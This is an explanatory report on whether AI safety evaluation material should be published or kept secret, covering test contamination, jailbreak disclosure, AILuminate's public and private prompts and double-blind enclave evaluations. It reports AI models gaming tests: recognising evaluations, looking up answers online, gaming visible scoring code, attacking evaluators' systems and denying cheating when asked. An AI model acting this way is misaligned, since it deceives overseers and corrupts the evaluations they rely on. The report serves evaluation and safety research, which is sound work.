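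Anthropic tested these changes on 10 models. Among the Claude models, the rewritten scenarios alone reduced voiced awareness by a median of 21.7%, the message checker alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had voiced awareness in 40% of conversations would still do so in about 21% with both changes. Some clues have to stay, because a scenario that tests whether a model will misuse secret information must give it that information.

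Anthropic expects the changes to reduce silent awareness too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. For most models, rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar. Perhaps awareness had not affected their behaviour much, or perhaps they still recognised the tests and stopped mentioning it. Anthropic published the improved scenarios, so they may end up in future models' training data.

### Looking up the answers

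An AI agent with internet access can find a published test while taking it, even if the test appeared after the model's training ended.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and searched its records for leaks. One set, MedMCQA, comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and many websites have copied it. For about 24% of those questions, the agent found a page containing both the question and the answer. It got about 95% of these questions right, compared with 85% of the rest. With these numbers, the contamination formula gives a total score of about 87%, which is inflated by roughly 2.4 points if the two groups of questions were equally hard.

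The researchers also recorded the agent's provisional answers. On MedMCQA, these were right 19% of the time at the step where the agent found the answer and 79% at the next step. These figures somewhat exaggerate the jump, because the researchers counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong.

Their headline figure is that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. This appears to be the gap between the agent's score on a set of 149 difficult questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 of them where its searches turned up no trace of the benchmark (20.8%). The agent found the answers to only three of the 149, which could account for 2 points at most, so the true effect on that set was probably smaller than 4 points.

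Frequent leaks do not always distort scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, because it could already answer nearly all the questions.

AI agents have found test answers online. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cheating. One of the tests, Cybench, uses 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the model has to find a secret string of text. GPT-5 solved challenges using online solutions three times, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 sometimes downloaded a newer version of the software and read the fix. These cases were rare, at 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench logs, but the true rates may be higher.

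More recent tests found much higher rates of attempted cheating. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. We can't compare these rates directly with CAISI's because AISI's include failed attempts and other methods, such as attacks on the testing software.

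AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. Models often did not admit to cheating when asked, so AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing any capability results. To their knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results.

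A model may also cheat because it has recognised the test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's March 2026 account of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web-browsing test, as an example of a model exploiting its knowledge that it was being tested.

Seeing a test's scoring code can help a model as much as seeing the answers. According to R&D World, METR found in 2025 that models gamed the score in every run of certain AI research tasks where they could see the scoring code. Evaluators can publish their scoring code and still keep it out of the test environment, but an agent with open internet access might download it.

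### Whether gaming is a reason for secrecy

The argument for secrecy is strongest for test items with fixed answers. Once these items are online, nobody can reliably remove them from every copy of the internet that developers use for training. The AAIMES Network concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce contamination only by withholding a large proportion of their items.

Secret test questions can also leak. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface, the questions pass through the developer's servers. Developers collected questions from Chatbot Arena this way. A company that funds a private test may also get to see it, as OpenAI did with much of the mathematics test FrontierMath.

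Keeping the questions secret also does not stop a developer from reporting the best of many attempts. The developer can submit many variants of a model, see their scores and choose which one to publish, without ever seeing the questions. The evaluator can prevent this by testing the chosen model again on new questions or by publishing every score.

A model may also recognise a secret test by its style. Nayan and colleagues checked this with prompts in which some realistic requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual conversation. Several models that had seemed good at spotting tests now did no better than chance. The AUROC of one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508. These models had mostly been recognising the format, so they would probably flag a new secret test if it looked like the old ones. All were fairly small open models, and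 larger ones may detect subtler clues.

Errors in a secret test can go unnoticed for longer. Among the tests CAISI reviewed, successful cheating was most common in its own partly private version of CVE-Bench, in which models must exploit a known software flaw. In 4.8% of the logs, the model got credit without using that flaw. GPT-4o, for instance, kept sending random data to a server until the server stopped responding. CAISI found these cases only when it searched its old logs. By then, the public version's developers had released an update that closed several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt it.

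Publishing a test's items lets other people find such errors. After OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on that test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company then examined the public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken, so it withdrew its recommendation. An outside company could not have found the same problem in a private test this way, though this does not show that private tests contain more errors than public ones.

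The risk of gaming therefore justifies keeping many test items and their answers private, but it does little to justify hiding the rest of the tooling. Inspect and other public harnesses can run private items, and evaluators can describe their scoring rules without giving away the answers. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, suggests that test developers could share solution files only on request. Logs are a harder case because outsiders need them to check for cheating, but a complete log contains the questions and often the answers.

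## What open evaluation tools give to attackers

Publishing a safety test can help people who want to misuse AI as well as people who want to make it safer. How much it helps attackers depends mostly on what the release contains.

### What a release can contain

A general harness such as Inspect contains no information about weapons or the weaknesses of any particular model. An automated adversarial tester is more useful to an attacker, who could run it to find inputs that make a model misbehave. Petri is one example, and *AVISE* (2026) describes another, built to test the security of AI systems.

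Some releases contain finished attacks, such as collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. These collections spare attackers from having to find their own. Readers could also learn from the answers to test questions about weapons or cyberattacks, without using an AI model. Even a table of results could help an attacker choose a model, if it showed which one most often complied with dangerous requests.

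The risk of publishing a finding can also depend on its form. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a scientific insight mostly helps skilled people, while working code is especially useful to less skilled people who could not have written it. By this reasoning, a general description of a type of jailbreak is less risky than a prompt that anyone can copy and paste.

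### Marginal uplift

The marginal uplift of a release is how much more harm people could do with it than without it. A similar idea is common in the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) examines how much risk these models add relative to existing technology and closed models, given the defences society already has.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes uplift in the number of attacks, in their chance of success, and in the size and value of the victims that attackers can reach. These effects multiply. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year and 10% succeed, an average of one successful attack. If a release leads to 12 attempts and a 15% success rate, the average rises to 1.8, so the release adds 0.8 successful attacks a year. But if a similar tool had already raised the average to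 1.7, the new release would add only 0.1.

The answer therefore depends on the baseline, which changes over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that when developers measure risk against a shifting baseline, the total can grow unnoticed. If 20 releases each raised the existing risk by 5%, each increase would look fairly harmless, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.7.

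Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what they would want the whole field to do. Researchers sometimes argue that their own decision makes no difference because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that argument out of the decision.

### The case for secrecy

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, criticise as incomplete the common view that it is dangerous to share anything that might help terrorists. A fuller case for keeping evaluation material secret needs to show that the material works, that attackers lack it and would use it, and that they would gain more from it than defenders would.

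Good test material often works because evaluators check it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question in WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. But *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. The same is true of a human reader. Jailbreaks are closer to ready for use, but they can stop working once the developer of a hosted model (one that runs only on the company's servers) learns about them.

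Whether attackers lack the material depends on who they are. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. A state weapons programme may have its own virologists, and a person with no training could do little with a virology protocol. Publication would therefore matter most to people in between.

The usual objection is that the material is already public in some form. The industry consortium MLCommons, for example, took the attacks for its jailbreak test from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. AI models are also making an answer key less useful. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, reports that the leading models have surpassed its human-expert baselines, so an attacker who could get such a model to answer freely would have less need for the key. However, Shevlane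 and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. Even someone who could find every jailbreak on a list would save time if the jailbreaks were already collected and tested.

Software attackers use what others publish. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that, compared with limited disclosure, full disclosure of software flaws made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets. It also raised the risk of a first attack after someone had reported the flaw. This is good evidence about software flaws, but it may not apply to biology, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) raises the concern that a report could draw attention to a threat even if it contained no useful instructions.

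The premise about defenders is the most disputed. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can write a fix in weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. To fix that flaw completely, building owners all over the world would have had to replace their master-key systems by hand. Some biological threats are even harder to defend against, because there may be no vaccine.

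There are also good arguments for openness. *AVISE* argues that if researchers stopped publishing tools for attacking AI systems, only malicious people would have sophisticated ones. The largest developers could still build their own, but the claim may well be true of small companies and universities. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier objects more broadly that government secrecy about terrorism may hinder "dumb" terrorists but also prevents the public from judging whether the defences work.

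WMDP is a more concrete example of how open tests help defenders. Li, Pan and colleagues published it partly so that researchers could develop "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a model. They argued that private tests were holding this research back. Their own unlearning method lowered models' WMDP scores while mostly preserving their general abilities. Because WMDP is public, outside researchers can use it to compare such methods.

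### Swire's model and Kerckhoffs's principle

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire published a model to explain why programmers and soldiers give opposite advice about secrecy. Programmers often say that there is no security through obscurity, while the Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the model, in which the right policy depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

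| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A public evaluation harness fits the open-source case, since it helps many testers and gives attackers little. Jailbreaks against a hosted AI model are closer to information sharing, because the developer needs to know about them but attackers could use them too. Detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous are closer to the military case. Anyone applying this disclosure model still has to do the hard part, which is estimating how much a release would help defenders and how much it would help attackers.

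Swire also explained why secrecy works better in some settings than others. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the theory, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but others soon learn to walk around it. Firewalls, packaged software and encryption all face repeated attacks by people who share what they learn. AI models do too, since anyone can try many prompts and post the successful ones. Developers therefore should not expect weaknesses in their safeguards to stay secret for long.

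However, attackers do not always get unlimited attempts. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), a message to a security mailing list, includes a disagreement between Aitel and Swire about this. Aitel had argued that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary, and Swire replied that this may be impossible when the program runs on someone else's system. Both points apply to AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model and attack it in private for as long as they like, whereas the developer of a hosted model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Swire's draft treats hidden cameras as an exception to the problem with the pit, because an attacker can pass a camera without noticing it. Developers may likewise have good reason to keep the details of their misuse monitoring secret.

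The programmers' slogan goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century Dutch cryptographer. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which must still be kept secret. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from a Princeton technology policy centre, explains that keys make better secrets than designs because users can easily change a key and calculate how hard a random one would be to guess.

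AI safeguards have no equivalent of a random key. A developer can block each jailbreak it finds, but it can't prove that none remain or calculate how long an attacker would need to find another. Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful advice to developers, who should assume that attackers will learn how their safeguards work. But the principle doesn't make it harmless to publish a list of known weaknesses. If a safeguard isn't secure once attackers know how it works, disclosure can do real damage before anyone replaces it.

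Like the risk of gaming, the principle supports making the evaluation harness public and keeping the test items secret, since evaluators can replace items that leak. But test items are much more expensive than keys. WMDP's 4,157 questions cost over $200,000, or at least $48 each, while a computer can generate a new key for almost nothing.

### Two cases compared

One way to decide whether to publish is to compare the attacks that a release would enable with those it would prevent. The numbers here are invented to illustrate which facts matter.

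Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers have the skill to use a harness, and 98% of them could write one or get one elsewhere. Publishing a harness then helps only the other 20. If one in 20 of those succeeds in an attack that would otherwise have failed, publication enables one attack. Suppose also that small companies and universities use the free harness to find and fix weaknesses, which prevents five attacks. Publication then prevents four more attacks than it enables. It would enable more than it prevents only if over 10% of the attackers had no other way to get a harness.

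Now suppose an evaluator has a list of jailbreaks that work on an open-weight model, and 1,000 people would like to misuse that model. Copying a prompt takes little skill, so suppose 60% of them could find equivalent jailbreaks without the list and the other 400 could not. At the same 5% success rate, publishing the list enables 20 attacks. Publication prevents few attacks, because the developer can't recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Companies that offer the model as a service can add filters, and the developer can make its next model more resistant. If these measures prevent one attack, publication causes 19 more attacks than it prevents. For publication to break even, 98% of the 1,000 people would need to be able to find equivalent jailbreaks without the list.

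Attackers might already have very well-known jailbreaks, so publishing those would change little. If an evaluator publishes a list of jailbreaks for a hosted model, the developer could block them all, but the evaluator could achieve this by sending the developer the list privately. Publishing should therefore be compared with telling the people who can fix the problem, rather than with saying nothing. Private reports are less useful when thousands of organisations run the model and nobody knows who they all are.

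Counting attacks also treats them all as equally bad. One attack with a pandemic pathogen could do more harm than thousands of frauds, so a small chance of enabling one might justify secrecy even if publication prevented more attacks overall. For a similar reason, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) judged the material in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

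### What evaluators have published and withheld

The published WMDP test covers knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of dangerous knowledge, but its developers removed sensitive and export-controlled information. In biology, they mostly chose material they thought would add little risk if public, and the only questions they included about releasing a pandemic pathogen concern historical attacks.

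The filtered benchmark may be safer but less informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than a real task. Filtering may be part of the reason, although multiple-choice questions would tend to have this problem without it.

SecureBio restricts access to its Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can give practical help with problems in virus research. It published a paper about the test, but according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the 322 questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists three more biology tests that are not public and reports that SecureBio licenses evaluations to several leading developers.

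The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, sorts such tests by risk. It lists WMDP as public, the Virology Capabilities Test as private and dual-use (useful for both good and harm), and SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test as private and high-risk. Scores can be published even when the questions are private, and SecureBio posts all of its model scores on a public dashboard. Developers can also disclose how they marked the answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results on these private tests, mentions removing a stray dollar sign from answers so that a formatting quirk would not make the model look less capable.

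Another SecureBio test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts and measures whether models refuse the right biology requests. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (*BioTIER*, 2026) say they released it to help developers restrict the tiny fraction of biological information that could lead to catastrophe while leaving the rest available. A test of refusals does not need an answer key, so it probably helps attackers less, though the choice of prompts may reveal what experts worry about most.

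Other teams have redacted or delayed their releases. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety test, allows prompts and responses to be redacted in its release format but keeps the labels and identifiers, so outsiders can recalculate the statistics without reading the dangerous parts. The Frontier Model Forum announced a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats but said publication would have to wait for a review of whether the information was hazardous.

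In cybersecurity, the decision to publish often depends on whether the flaw has been fixed. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) studied real flaws that were not yet public. The researchers reported the flaws privately and withheld the targets, the exploit instructions, the full logs and the patches, since a patch can show an attacker where the flaw is. They published anonymised outcomes and enough material to reproduce the overall analysis.

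MLCommons was especially cautious with its jailbreak test, which covered eight open-weight models. Maple and colleagues published the scoring rubric and the grader's error rates but withheld the prompts, templates and code. They treated each disclosure as irreversible and noted that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model. Auditors and trusted researchers can see the evidence under controlled conditions. By contrast, the widely used JailbreakBench requires researchers who submit attacks to make them public.

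MLCommons also withheld each model's results for individual types of harm because it could not yet report them with adequate margins of error. Child-safety experts advised that the results for child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons now expects to publish them. For weapons of mass harm, another extremely sensitive category, it expects to publish only figures pooled across all models.

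General guidance differs mainly in whether it defaults to openness or caution. The AAIMES Network tells evaluators to aim for maximum transparency but withhold specific things, such as jailbreak methods and datasets on weapons and cyberattacks. It suggests that they describe how they built and checked a secret dataset, and perhaps provide artificial examples. The Frontier Model Forum defaults to caution in biology, and would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. Many of the experts it consulted wanted developers to publish the methods they used to get a model's best performance, but the Forum recommends sharing these only within trusted groups.

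The Forum also reports that some experts think transparency should depend on the result. They want more disclosure when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. If the model does have the ability, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This seems sensible, but a developer that normally publishes a lot would hint that its model has the ability by suddenly publishing less.

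### How little anyone has measured

No published study appears to have measured how much evaluation tools help attackers. The closest evidence is research on software flaws, which concerns a different kind of information. Evaluators have therefore relied on expert judgement for the decisions above.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations of open-weight models do not systematically compare them with tools people already have. Mueller and Donoughe write that it is still unclear how scores on tests like SecureBio's translate into real-world risk. If so, the risk from releasing the test questions themselves is even less certain.

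Experiments could help with some of this. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, have funded a trial in which some novices attempt a laboratory procedure with an AI model and others with only the internet. Researchers could adapt this design to evaluation tools by giving two groups the same model but giving only one group a list of jailbreaks. Both groups would try to get the model to answer harmless requests it had been trained to refuse, and the difference in their success would estimate the list's marginal uplift. A similar trial of weapons questions would be harder, because researchers would need to substitute harmless knowledge that was just as difficult to find and use.

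## Arrangements between fully public and fully secret

Evaluators who publish their harness and keep their test items private still have to decide who else may see the items and for how long, and who looks after them. They can choose from several compromises or combine them.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public method, private items | Everyone sees the harness and scoring rules, but only the evaluator sees the items | Models memorising answers, and attackers copying dangerous items | Outsiders can't find faulty items | The items reach the developer's servers when the evaluator tests a hosted model |
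| Public sample and held-out set | Everyone sees some items, and the evaluator keeps the rest | Contamination that nobody notices | The evaluator has to write more items | One set is harder than the other |
| Scheduled replacement | Only the evaluator sees current and reserve items | Old leaks inflating new scores | A steady supply of new items | Scores from different years are hard to compare |
| Delayed publication | Everyone sees the items once the evaluator retires them | Errors staying hidden for good | A replacement for every published item | Corrections come too late for the release decision |
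| Full detail for vetted parties | Approved researchers and officials see everything | Dangerous material becoming public | Vetting and secure storage | One recipient leaks the material |
| Neutral custodian | An outside body holds the tests, and developers see their scores | Developers choosing or studying the questions | Long-term funding and staff | The custodian makes mistakes or depends on the companies it tests |
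| Secure computing | The evaluator can't see the model's weights, and the developer can't see the items | Each side copying the other's secrets | Engineering, legal agreements and code review | The hardware or software has a flaw |

### The Canadian scheme

The AAIMES Network's general guidance on what to share, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, makes transparency the default. Under this guidance, evaluators should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. They should disclose more when the system could have a greater impact or poses a greater risk.

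The institute distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the results, but not enough to help anyone misuse a model. Trusted parties, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

The scheme also lists three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding: datasets with dangerous content, such as detailed answers about making weapons; findings from adversarial testing that could help people attack a model; and test items that would lose their value if they got into training data.

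The reason for withholding material affects who can safely see it. A developer needs to know about a jailbreak that works on its model, but it shouldn't see held-out test items, because it could train on them. A government institute that doesn't train models could receive both. An evaluator therefore can't simply rank the three audiences from least to most trusted and give each one more than the last.

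The institute says it is an open question how much test data to withhold, and outside evaluators are still debating it. The network has not settled the wider question of what to share and what to restrict. Its members completed their first best-practice guide when they met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the Canadian scheme separately from that guide, among members' contributions on open questions. The scheme requires trusted parties to have an established role in improving safety in the public interest, but it has no other procedure for deciding who qualifies.

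### How AILuminate divides its prompts

MLCommons, an industry consortium, combines several of these arrangements in AILuminate, its safety test for general-purpose chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the test, which uses prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly, and others imitate someone who knows a little about safeguards and might, for example, claim to be a safety researcher.

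Three main suppliers wrote the prompts, and MLCommons randomly drew two sets of 12,000 from them. Developers can use the practice set to look for problems. The official set, which is confidential, determines a chatbot's grade. At the time of the paper, anyone could download 10% of the practice set and request the rest. The MLCommons website describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public, which may only mean they are available on request.

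MLCommons publishes its harness and its definitions of an unacceptable answer but keeps the details of its grader secret. The grader is a group of AI models that jointly decide whether each answer breaks the rules. If developers had a copy, they could build it into their chatbot as a filter and block every answer it would mark as unsafe. The chatbot would then get a perfect score even if it still gave harmful answers that the grader missed.

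The grade depends on how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers compared with a reference system. MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring small open-weight models and using the worse score. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot at 1% would be "Very Good" and one at 6% would be "Poor". Only a chatbot at 0.1% or below can be "Excellent".

Keeping the grader secret makes its mistakes harder to investigate. Ghosh and colleagues think these mistakes are the largest source of error in the scores. They designed the grader to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it marks many acceptable answers as unsafe. The resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade. Much of this bias cancels out because the same grader marks the reference system. But outsiders can't check whether the grader is harsher on one company's style of answer than on another's.

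MLCommons also has rules meant to prevent gaming. Developers can't run the official test whenever they like, which makes it harder to try many versions and report the best. They may not tune a chatbot to refuse whole topics just because the test covers them. If a company advertises a grade and then changes the chatbot's weights, system prompt or safety features, it must present the new version as untested. MLCommons can permanently ban a company that breaks the rules. However, it checks compliance partly through the developers' own declarations.

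MLCommons has published AILuminate grades for chatbots in English and French, and is developing Chinese and Hindi versions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. A good grade is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot would hold up against a skilled attacker, which version 1.0 is not designed to imitate.

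### Comparing public and private scores

When an evaluator publishes some items and holds back others, a large gap between the two scores can reveal contamination. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 public items right but only 65 of 100 private ones. The gap is 15 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/100) ≈ 0.062

This is about 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 27 points. If the model were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap of 15 points or more, in either direction, about 2% of the time.

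A leak would have to be large to cause such a gap. If the model's true accuracy is 65% and it gets 95% of leaked items right, half of the public items must have leaked to raise its public score to 80%.

The gap points to contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. If the evaluator published the easier items and kept the harder ones, a model trained on none of them could show the same gap. MLCommons avoids this problem by drawing both sets at random from one pool. Any remaining difference in difficulty is due to chance, which the standard error takes into account.

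An evaluator who didn't divide the items at random can test an older model that finished training before the public items appeared. If the older model gets 70 of the public items and 60 of the private ones right, about 10 points of the newer model's 15-point gap probably come from the difference in difficulty. The other 5 points are very weak evidence of contamination, because their standard error is about 9 if all four scores are independent. The standard error would probably be somewhat smaller in practice, since both models answered the same items.

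Larger prompt sets can reveal smaller gaps. If a chatbot gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts and 1.3% of its 12,000 official ones, the gap would be 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.14 points. The true uncertainty would be larger because suppliers could write some prompts as variants of others, and a chatbot will tend to respond similarly to similar prompts.

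Close scores on the public and private items do not rule out gaming. The private items may also have leaked, or the developer may have trained the model on similar questions, raising both scores.

### Replacing items and publishing the old ones

Even a well-kept private set is likely to leak eventually, so MLCommons had its suppliers write reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. It can compare a chatbot's results on new and old prompts, using the same kind of calculation as for public and private items. This comparison matters because MLCommons reported at launch that it was not searching the internet for leaked prompts.

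Replacing test items can be expensive. Replacing a quarter of a 12,000-item set every year would require 3,000 new items. At the WMDP test's cost of at least $48 per question, they would cost at least $144,000 a year. AILuminate's prompts probably cost less, since they don't need answers that experts have checked.

Replacing test items also makes it harder to track progress. If the average score drops after an update, the new items may be harder, or the old ones may have leaked. The evaluator can investigate by running some older models on both versions. MLCommons requires companies to state which version they used and to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

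Once evaluators retire a test question, they have less reason to hide it. If they publish it, outsiders can check whether it was fair and whether the grader marked the answers correctly. MLCommons has reserved the right to publish its prompts, so it could do this.

How long an evaluator should wait before publishing test items depends on why they were secret. If the only concern is contamination, the evaluator can publish them as soon as it stops using them, although developers could still use them to learn the style of the test. It can publish software flaws after programmers have fixed them and users have installed the update. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous may never be safe to publish. Delayed publication also comes too late to correct a mistaken release decision. If a developer releases a model in March because of a faulty test, and the evaluator publishes the items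 the following March, people will have used the model for a year.

### Vetted readers and neutral custodians

Evaluators can get some outside scrutiny sooner by showing everything to a few approved people, as SecureBio does with its virology test. But each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking the items in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 33% with 20. Evaluators can lower the risk by letting people read the items under supervision instead of sending out copies.

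Another option is for a neutral body to keep the tests and run them. The Canadian institute thinks impartial third parties, including the network's own members, are well suited to keeping held-out test sets. Anthropic had a similar aim when it transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, but Petri is public. A custodian of secret tests has much more power, because it decides which questions count, who may see them and when to admit a mistake.

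Custodians with enough expertise and no ties to the industry are hard to find. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* thanks the sponsors who made AILuminate possible and lists Amazon and Anthropic among the organisations whose staff have contributed to its working group. Ghosh and colleagues report that sponsoring companies could choose to have their systems in the first set of results. None of this shows that MLCommons favoured anyone, and developers' staff bring useful knowledge. But a reader who can't see the official prompts or the grader has to judge MLCommons partly by its reputation and rules.

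### Running a secret test on a secret model

To test a hosted model, evaluators ordinarily have to send their prompts to the developer. They could avoid this if the developer gave them the model's weights, but developers rarely agree. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that the weights can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and that governments and companies also worry that theft could threaten national security or lead to misuse.

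A secure enclave offers a way around this. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The computer's chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software running in the enclave. Anyone who receives the signed fingerprint can compare it with the fingerprint of the software they expected. Each side can use this check, known as remote attestation, to find out what will happen to its data before sending any.

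*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure. One party rents and starts the enclave, which lets it shut the enclave down but gives it no other special privileges. Both parties check the software's fingerprint. The developer then uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the test items and its own code. Each party reviews the other's code, and the test runs only after both have approved. The results go to the recipients the parties have agreed on.

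The code itself may contain trade secrets, so each party can hide some of it. The software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can then be fairly confident that the developer's code won't copy the questions, even without reading all of it.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial in 2024 by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. The trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the test.

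The first trial with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a non-profit that researches AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reserve AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to the AILuminate prompts.

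Trask and colleagues give no scores in their technical report, so the trial is evidence about the method and not about the model's safety. They also describe weaknesses in the method. Google's model relied on some proprietary code that would have been too difficult to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it all against the approved list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm that the fingerprint was correct.

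The trial's most serious weakness is probably that Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave's protection normally depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together to break it. The evaluators were still much better protected than they would have been using Google's ordinary interface, but part of that protection depended on trusting Google. A test on another company's cloud, with someone else checking the attestation, would be more convincing.

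Enclaves can also have security flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions several known types of attack and explains that users can refuse to trust a version with a known flaw, because the fingerprint covers the enclave's software. The trial used a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many working together. OpenMined warned after the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about a model.

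Encryption slows the processor by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review are a greater burden than the extra computing. They hope standard procedures will eventually remove most of the legal and review work. NIST has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on private evaluations and plans to use the findings to inform voluntary standards.

Even with a perfect enclave, evaluators would need evidence that the weights inside were the same ones the developer's customers use. The developer also couldn't fix the weaknesses a test reveals unless the evaluator shared some of the hidden prompts or responses.

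### Trusting whoever holds the tests

Each of these arrangements protects secrets by limiting what most people can check. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, complained that the wider research community could not corroborate outside evaluators' tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They also noted that the UK institute had published results for five unnamed models. Readers had to trust the institute's results and could not use them to choose a safer model.

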